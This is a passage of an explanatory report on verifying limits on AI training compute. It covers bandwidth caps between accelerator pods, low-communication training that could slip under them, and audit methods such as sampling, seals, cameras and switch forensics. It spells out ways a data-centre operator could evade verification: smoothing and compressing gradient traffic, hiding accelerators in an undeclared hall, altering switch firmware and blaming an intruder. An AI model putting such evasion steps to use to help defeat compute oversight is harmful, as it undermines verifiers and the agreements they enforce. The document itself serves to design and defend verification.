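Loading a model is legitimate but needs more bandwidth than the limit allows. At 1 megabit a second, copying Llama 3.1 405B into a pod's memory would take 75 days. Scher and Thiergart would allow a short period of high bandwidth, for instance once every 48 hours. The pod could use the same period to exchange gradients, which would take about 16 seconds at 400 gigabits a second. However, it would run about 28,000 training steps between exchanges, far more than the few hundred in the experiments Scher and Thiergart cite. Sarbakysh and Moskvin point out that loading, unlike training, moves data in only one direction, and they suggest sending the weights through a server that the verifier trusts.

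An operator might instead give each pod a different set of the model's layers. The pods would then exchange activations rather than gradients. Activations are the intermediate results for each token. Scher and Thiergart calculate that a 1-megabit limit would let through activations for 12.5 tokens a second, for a model designed to keep its activations small. Llama's training processed 2.6 million tokens a second. Even if the operator compressed the activations 100-fold, training would run about 2,000 times slower than Llama's.

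### A prototype on four accelerators

Sarbakysh and Moskvin built and tested a simple version of such a limit in a project that Scher supervised for MIRI's technical governance team. They used two servers, each with two A100 accelerators, joined by a 100-gigabit Ethernet link. A monitoring program read the servers' network counters every 15 seconds, and most of the analysis used five-minute averages.

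| Work | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training of two language models | 2–3 GB/s |
| Answering text queries | About 10 KB/s |
| Generating images | Peaks of about 700 KB/s |
| Generating video | Below 1 MB/s |
| Low-communication training (DiLoCo) | Little or none, with spikes of 150–200 MB/s |

Sarbakysh and Moskvin set the threshold at 1 megabyte a second, eight times Scher and Thiergart's 1 megabit. All the inference tests stayed below it once the model had loaded. The margin for images was small, even though the test generated only one image every two seconds. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a rack of 72 accelerators running R1 could need about 1.4 megabytes a second for text alone. A usable limit therefore has to depend on the pod's size and workload.

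The evasion test used DiLoCo, with two servers that each trained separately for 500 steps and then averaged their changes to the model. Total traffic fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but its spikes were still at least 150 times the threshold, so the monitor raised an alarm.

A more careful operator could spread the same data evenly over time. Ten terabytes at 2 gigabytes a second takes about 83 minutes. If the DiLoCo run lasted equally long, its 100 gigabytes averaged only 20 megabytes a second, and compressing the data a further 20 times would bring the rate down to the threshold. Sarbakysh and Moskvin describe their attempt as naive, and it doesn't show how well the limit would work against a determined engineer.

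They also call the mechanism "trivially spoofable in this implementation". The monitoring program runs on the prover's servers, so the prover controls every stage of the measurement and can change the numbers. The prototype therefore replaced the switch's self-report with a server's self-report. The program also monitored only the main Ethernet card and PCIe, not the management network. An operator could send data between two readings without triggering the first alarm, though another alarm would go off if the total reached 2 gigabytes in an hour.

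If a bandwidth limit stops gradients from getting through, verification doesn't depend on devices reporting that traffic truthfully. But the operator can remove the limit if software on the operator's own server enforces it.

### Who controls the limiter

Amodo Design moved the limiter off the server's main processor in 2026. According to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, its prototype uses a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processor and memory. The DPU limits the bandwidth of each tray, the unit that holds a few accelerators in a rack. Sarbakysh and Moskvin consider the prototype a success but give no measurements from it.

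Altered software on the server's main processor should not be able to change a limit on a properly isolated DPU. In NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, a BlueField-4 DPU controls all network traffic into and out of each compute tray. NVIDIA presents this as a way for cloud providers to extend their own trusted software into the network. Broadcom (2026) lists hardware rate limits for each port among the features of its Thor Ultra network card. The parts needed to enforce a cap are therefore on the market, but the data centre's operator would normally configure them and so could change the cap.

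Bandwidth limits enforced by the DPU may be good enough if the AI developer rents its accelerators, because the cloud provider can set the limits and the developer can't change them. If the developer owns the data centre, or the provider is helping it cheat, the verifier would have to hold the DPU's administrator keys and know that nobody had replaced its firmware. It would also have to check that no cable bypasses the DPU. NVLink, for example, bypasses it, so limiting each tray's network traffic would still leave all 72 accelerators in the rack able to train together.

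Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* suggests placing two bandwidth limiters in series, one made by the verifier and one by the operator. Traffic can't exceed the lower of the two caps, so the verifier can rely on its own device even if the operator's limiter does nothing. The verifier's device doesn't have to read or store data, and the operator can encrypt everything that passes through it. The operator can therefore accept this device much more easily than a tap, though the verifier could still interrupt the service by setting its cap too low.

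### Training with less communication

The two devices in series enforce a bandwidth limit, but someone still has to choose it, and the proposed limits differ by a factor of a thousand. Lucid Computing recommends 1 gigabit a second for a pod of 72 accelerators, to leave room for images, repeated context and the overhead of web requests. The table shows how long R1's gradients would take to cross at each limit. The last column assumes that the operator compresses the gradients 117-fold, as researchers did with CocktailSGD.

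| Limit in each direction | Time for one exchange | Time after 117-fold compression |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 Mb/s (Scher and Thiergart) | 124 days | 25 hours |
| 1 MB/s (Sarbakysh and Moskvin) | 15.5 days | 3.2 hours |
| 1 Gb/s (Lucid Computing) | 3 hours | 1.5 minutes |

If an operator could use this compression and exchange gradients only every 500 steps, or about every 83 minutes, the 1-megabit limit would make training about 18 times slower. The 1-megabyte limit would make it only 2.3 times slower, which a determined operator might accept, and the 1-gigabit limit would not slow it.

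It is uncertain whether both savings would work together on a model this large. DiLoCo matched ordinary training on a 150-million-parameter model with 500 steps between synchronizations. On a 1.1-billion-parameter model, it did slightly worse than ordinary training at 125 steps and worse still at 500. The CocktailSGD result came from fine-tuning an existing model. Scher and Thiergart expect the two kinds of saving to combine, but describe their 10,000-fold figure as rough.

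Training methods have also kept changing since their 2024 report. Streaming DiLoCo (2025) sends different parts of the model at different times, which lowers the traffic spikes that an alarm might detect. Low-communication training doesn't have to leave accelerators idle. Lucid Computing cites a utilisation of 36–41% for INTELLECT-1, which Prime Intellect trained on machines in several countries, against 38–43% for Llama 3 405B.

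Lucid Computing relies on memory limits as well as bandwidth limits. DiLoCo requires each pod to hold a complete copy of the model, and a pod of 72 accelerators has 13.5 terabytes of fast memory. Training a model with 60 trillion parameters, which Lucid Computing estimates is ten times the size of a current frontier model, would take at least 480 terabytes, about as much as 36 pods have.

An operator could split such a model across pods, but a router would send each request to a pod chosen at random from at least 100, so data meant for a particular pod would reach it at most 1% of the time. Lucid Computing estimates that the whole arrangement would multiply the cost of training by at least 350. That figure comes from an AI-generated analysis of a design that nobody has yet built or attacked.

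The memory restriction does little against smaller models. At the same eight bytes per parameter, training R1 takes about 5.4 terabytes, which fits in one of these pods. Lucid Computing acknowledges that its guarantees are weaker for models below the current frontier. Its design also burdens honest operators, because the pods may only answer requests. A model that searches the web or runs code would have to ask a program outside the pod to do it and receive the result as a new request.

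### Training that resembles inference

Reinforcement learning could invalidate the assumption behind all these limits. A model produces many answers to tasks, a program or another model grades them, and a comparatively small amount of conventional training adjusts the parameters. Much of the computation is inference, and its output is text that an interconnect limit has to let through.

The pods producing the answers would need updated weights from time to time. R1's weights take up 671 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, and sending them at 1 megabyte a second would take almost eight days, so the pods would have to work with an outdated model. Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave open how much that would reduce the value of the training. If a developer only uses a finished model to write training text for a new one, the pods need no updates. Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that interconnect limits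 might do little to slow training if most of its computation shifted to producing such text.

LoRA also weakens the limits, because the pods need to exchange gradients only for its added parameters. If those amount to 0.1% of R1, the gradients total 1.3 gigabytes, which the pods can send in 22 minutes under a limit of 1 megabyte per second.

In the example, the 8,192 accelerators declared as servers for users could spend the ninety days generating and grading answers to train the declared model. They would stay within the bandwidth limit, and the keys would not prevent this if the text left by the same approved route as answers to customers. California's threshold includes operations used for reinforcement learning, so a count based only on the 24,576 declared training accelerators could be too low. To detect the extra training work, the verifier would have to find out who requested the text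 and what happened to it afterwards.

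## Putting an audit together: inspection, sampling and mismatches

Encryption keys and bandwidth limits apply only to machines that the operator has declared. An inspector who walks along the racks can see the others too. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates on-site inspection as usable today and points to its long record elsewhere, notably in the checks that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) makes on nuclear material. But inspection takes a lot of labour and can't be continuous, so an audit has to combine visits with evidence that covers the time between them. One workable order is:

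1. The operator commits to an inventory and a cabling plan.
2. Inspectors count ports, cables and serial numbers at places drawn at random.
3. They seal whatever should stay unchanged and install cameras.
4. They compare their counts with the switches' own reports, signed boot records, power readings and hashed traffic records.

### Fixing the declaration before the visit

The inventory lists the device in each rack position, with its serial number. Scher and Thiergart suggest unique identifiers for chips as well, so that inspectors can check which chips are present as well as how many. In the cabling plan, every port is either listed with the port at the other end of its cable or declared empty. For a spine switch in the example, 48 of the leaf-facing ports are listed with a leaf switch and 16 are declared empty.

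The operator gives the verifier a hash of these records before learning where the inspectors will go. Otherwise it could correct the entries for the chosen racks and leave the rest false. If the operator hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes pairs of those hashes, and so on until one is left, it can later prove that a single entry belonged to the original records without revealing the others.

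Inspectors should sample from the building's rack positions, ports and rooms, because a sample drawn from the list of declared cables would never include an undeclared one. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA likewise treats the correctness of a declaration and its completeness as separate questions.

### What a cable count can show

A switch's software controls which ports appear in its reports, but it can't add or remove cables on the front panel. If an inspector counts 64 cables to leaf switches, altered firmware can't change the result. The count also includes cables to unlisted machines that would never answer a query.

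A cable may carry no traffic, and a breakout cable may split one port into several links. A cable labelled "storage" could connect to something else. Inspectors therefore have to follow some cables to the far end, which might also reveal an unlisted switch along the way.

Suppose that looking at a port takes ten seconds and tracing a cable takes two minutes. One person would need just under three hours to count the 1,024 leaf-facing ports in one block, and 34 hours to trace a cable from every one of them. At a site with 300,000 links, tracing everything would take 10,000 hours, more than five years of one person's work.

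### How many checks are enough

Random sampling avoids most of this work. If a fraction p of the records is false, one random check misses the false ones with probability 1 − p. The probability that k checks find at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Cankaya and colleagues give a rule for checking hashed traffic records. If a fraction p of the records is misreported, an auditor needs roughly 3 ÷ p checks for a 95% chance of finding a false one. With 3,200 checks, an auditor has about a 96% chance of detecting misreporting of 0.1%. The number of checks needed doesn't depend on the size of the site, so tracing 3,200 cables, which takes about 107 hours, gives the same chance of detection whether there are 30,000 links or 300,000.

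The formula requires the choice to be random, so the operator must not be able to predict it or steer inspectors towards a particular hall. The records have to be fixed beforehand. And each check has to recognise a false record when it meets one. If it does so only with probability d, the formula becomes

1 − (1 − pd)ᵏ

If d were 10%, the same 3,200 checks would succeed only 27% of the time, and if d were zero, no number of checks would succeed.

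An American smuggling case suggests how d can get close to zero. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the defendants sent restricted AI servers to China and put thousands of non-working replicas where the buyer was supposed to be storing the real ones. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* reports that the manufacturer's compliance team visited in August 2025 and recorded 2,107 servers. Prosecutors say a broker and others used a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto the replicas before a government inspection that December.

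These are allegations from the indictment. The broker has since pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to defraud the United States, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. A co-founder of the manufacturer has pleaded not guilty.

If the allegations are true, the auditors could have read every sticker in the warehouse without finding anything wrong, but switching on a few randomly chosen servers would have exposed the replicas. In a cluster, an inspector could have a server run a calculation, or unplug a cable and see which machine loses its connection.

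### Inspecting one, two or three blocks

A violation in the example cluster would be easy to detect this way. One accelerator contributes about 3.11 × 10²¹ operations in ninety days, so passing 10²⁶ in that time takes 32,151 accelerators, 7,575 more than the company declared. The spines in each block have spare ports for only 256 more at full speed, so at least 30 of the 32 blocks would have to contain undeclared accelerators (7,575 ÷ 256 ≈ 29.6).

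| Blocks inspected at random | Chance that all of them are honest | Chance of finding the breach |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 2/32 | 93.75% |
| 2 | 2/32 × 1/31 = 1/496 | 99.8% |
| 3 | 0 | 100% |

Inspecting three blocks is certain to expose a dishonest one, because at most two are honest. Inspectors might not need to count a whole block. The plan declares 8,192 spine ports empty, and with 30 dishonest blocks, 7,680 of them contain a cable. Checking one of these ports at random therefore has the same 94% chance of revealing a mismatch. A full count is still worth the three hours, because hidden machines could be attached elsewhere in the block.

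These probabilities assume that nobody unplugs the hidden leaf switches before the inspectors arrive. Short notice helps, as does visiting during the training run. The highest assurance level for AI audits includes short-notice inspections, destructive tests of sample hardware and continuous monitoring for deception. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that the researchers who defined this level call it "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

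### One undeclared hall

An operator that expects block inspections could instead put all 8,192 extra accelerators in one undeclared hall and connect the hall to a few core switches, in the tier that joins the blocks. Every block would then have exactly the declared 768 accelerators and 48 cables per spine. The spines would no longer have to misreport their state, and inspectors could examine all 32 blocks without finding a discrepancy.

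Random port checks would also often miss false entries. For a model the size of DeepSeek-R1, the hall could exchange gradients with the rest of the cluster through as few as three 400-gigabit ports, or 27 if each exchange had to finish within a second. If the cluster's switches had 100,000 ports in total, checking 3,200 at random would find at least one false entry 58% of the time if there were 27, and 9% of the time if there were three.

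The auditor should therefore look where the hidden traffic has to pass. There are few core switches, so inspectors can check every port on them and follow every cable. They can also trace the trays and ducts that carry cables out of the core switch room and account for each opening in the walls. A cable labelled as an internet or storage link has to end at the corresponding equipment.

If the hall is in another building, the gradients must cross the site boundary. Exchanging them at every step would take about 1.07 terabits a second each way, more than the 600 gigabits a second that Cankaya estimates a site with 200,000 accelerators would send out while answering queries. That much traffic would stand out on a boundary tap if the tap covered the right fibre. An operator could keep the traffic inconspicuous by exchanging gradients only every 500 steps. The hall's electricity use is harder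 to hide, since 1,024 more servers draw about 10 megawatts.

The IAEA addresses this problem through design information verification, in which inspectors compare a facility with its drawings, including during construction, to check that it has no hidden rooms or pipes. Baker and colleagues propose doing the same for data centres, but only as a supplement, because they expect that an operator could get around it. They put more weight on what people might tell inspectors, since a secret hall involves builders, electricians, maintenance staff, suppliers and purchasing clerks, any of whom might talk. The value of this depends on how many of them know what the hall is for and how loyal they are.

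Cankaya's account of deterrence shows what the change of layout gains the operator. In Cankaya's system overview for low-trust verification, cheating stops being worthwhile when

probability of detection × cost of being caught > expected gain

A penalty slightly larger than the gain is enough to deter cheating when the chance of detection is 94%, but at 9% the penalty has to be about eleven times the gain. The overview also warns that a cheater can rehearse in secret on a replica of the verification system and attempt only what has worked there.

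### Between visits

Inspectors could put a numbered seal over every port declared empty, which would take 8,192 seals in the example. Unlike a server, an empty port needs no maintenance, so a broken seal on one is hard to explain. Replacing a whole spine switch would still break 16 seals, however.

Cankaya treats seals as one helpful layer and doubts that anyone will soon make hardware fully tamper-evident against a highly capable adversary. In the proposed system, inspectors check the seals occasionally, at random, and continuous monitoring of people and the perimeter covers the time between checks.

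Data centres already have security cameras, but the operator normally controls the recordings. Baker and colleagues suggest tamper-evident cameras like those the IAEA uses, which inspectors check on site. In the smuggling case, surveillance cameras recorded the men preparing the replicas, and the Department of Justice published the pictures. An inspector who had seen that footage beforehand would have had little need for another test.

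*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would go further by requiring its parties to accept continuous on-site verification of how declared clusters use their chips. Its notes cite American meat plants, which can't slaughter animals unless government inspectors are present. But the draft would allow more sensitive facilities to give foreign inspectors less physical access and rely more on automated methods. This would weaken checks on cluster configurations, because automated methods are a poor substitute for a person counting cables.

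### What a mismatch can mean

An inspector will eventually find something that doesn't match the plan. Cankaya calls deciding what caused it the attribution problem. A failed hash check could result from an evasion attempt, a memory error caused by a cosmic ray, or a bug in the verifier's own software, and the failure alone doesn't show which. Deterrence weakens if operators learn that they can pass off every anomaly as a malfunction, but a verifier that treats every malfunction as a violation will soon cause the agreement to collapse. Cankaya cites the overconfident claims about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous evidence.

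Repairs alone will produce many mismatches. At the rate Meta reported while training Llama 3, the example's 24,576 declared accelerators would have about 13 interruptions a day. Suppose a technician swaps an accelerator after each one. If the operator updates its inventory weekly, up to about 91 entries, or 0.37%, will be out of date. An inspector who checks 3,200 serial numbers would then find about 12 wrong ones even if the operator is honest. Daily updates would reduce that to fewer than two.

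An audit can't detect false records at a rate of 0.1% unless the inventory's ordinary error rate is lower than that. The operator could log each part swap on the day it happens, with both serial numbers, and give the verifier a hash of the log every evening. It should also keep the removed parts in a sealed store until the verifier's next visit. Over ninety days, technicians would remove about 1,200 accelerators. If nobody checks where those go, an operator could declare working ones broken and use them to fill a seventh of the hidden hall.

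The type of mismatch is informative too:

| What the inspector finds | Ordinary explanation | Evasion that looks the same | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlisted serial number in a listed position | A repair missing from the log | A decoy installed for the visit | The removed part and its repair record |
| Cable in a port declared empty | A leftover from an earlier layout | A link to hidden machines | Tracing the cable to its far end |
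| Light leaving a port that the switch reports as off | A software fault | Altered firmware | Fitting a replacement switch |
| Broken seal on an empty port | An accident during nearby work | A link used between visits | Camera footage and entry records |

Cankaya recommends testing a verification system before deployment to learn which false alarms it typically produces. Baker and colleagues say the remaining work includes running pilot programmes, for instance through voluntary commitments by companies, and trying to defeat the resulting designs. Nobody appears to have published a trial of a complete audit of this kind, so it is unknown how often mismatches would occur when the operator is honest. The repair figures above are extrapolated from a single training run.

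### Hacked or cheating?

If an inspection finds altered firmware, the operator may be the victim. The cabling plan is the best early clue to whether this is so, because the operator wrote it and committed to it before the inspection.

In one version of the example, an intruder connects 256 accelerators per block that the operator owns and believes to be disconnected. An honest operator's inventory includes those machines, and its plan shows all 64 cables on each spine, so both match the inspectors' counts. The only false record is the switch's report that 16 ports are off, which a light meter can contradict. If the operator is cheating, the plan omits the 16 cables on those ports, and the inventory omits the machines at the other end, whose racks an intruder could not have brought in.

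Even an honest operator's cabling plan can be wrong if it is generated automatically from what the switches report, because a hacked switch would corrupt the plan as well. The plan should therefore come from construction drawings and installation records. The inventory of accelerators is a firmer test, since the manufacturer's delivery records can confirm it.

A careful operator could cheat by posing as the victim of an intrusion. It would declare the extra accelerators as idle, connect them through altered spines and blame an intruder if anyone noticed. But the verifier already knows from the inventory that 32,768 accelerators are in the building, so the operator has revealed most of what it would want to hide. The training software also has to be set up to include the extra machines and send them data, and an intruder would have had to change those settings during the run without the operator's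 engineers noticing. The auditor can ask for the settings and interview the engineers separately.

### After the mismatch

The easiest next step is to repeat the check with a different inspector and instrument, in case the first inspector miscounted or the first meter was faulty. If the mismatch persists, inspectors should trace the cables involved before anyone has time to move them.

Then they can isolate the switch and image it, making a complete copy of its storage and memory for later study. They should keep the power on until they have copied the memory, and avoid the switch's own commands, which malware such as LINE VIPER can subvert. Specialists can remove the storage chips and read them on another machine. Reading the running memory without the switch's software is harder and may need the manufacturer's help.

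Finally, the inspectors can replace the suspect switch with one they brought and plug in the same cables. If the replacement detects 64 live leaf-facing ports where the old switch listed 48, the inspectors know that 64 is the correct count. A laboratory that both sides accept then examines the old switch to find out who altered it and when.

Cankaya wants both sides to agree in advance on an escalation procedure that ends with a finding of either technical error or malice, but leaves its design as an open question. Baker and colleagues suggest some possible steps. A standing commission of experts from both sides could handle requests for clarification. A focused investigation could raise the sampling rate at the suspect site, much as the IAEA sometimes repeats a nuclear facility's whole inventory, which is slow and expensive. The next step could be more intrusive access and, in extreme cases,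 an order to switch clusters off while the investigation continues.

They also mention partial penalties for ambiguous findings, to deter an operator from building up a large violation through many small, deniable ones. Such penalties would sometimes punish an operator for an intruder's tampering. It would be fairer to reserve them for operators with a pattern of unexplained mismatches, and to waive them for an operator that reports a suspicious switch before the inspectors find it. Without that waiver, an honest operator that discovers altered firmware has a reason to wipe the switch and say nothing, which would destroy the evidence that could clear it.

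The auditor can also correct the compute count before anyone settles who is to blame for the altered switches. If the evidence shows that all 32,768 accelerators took part for the full ninety days, the run used 1.02 × 10²⁶ operations and the model is above the American threshold. An honest operator can accept that correction without admitting wrongdoing.
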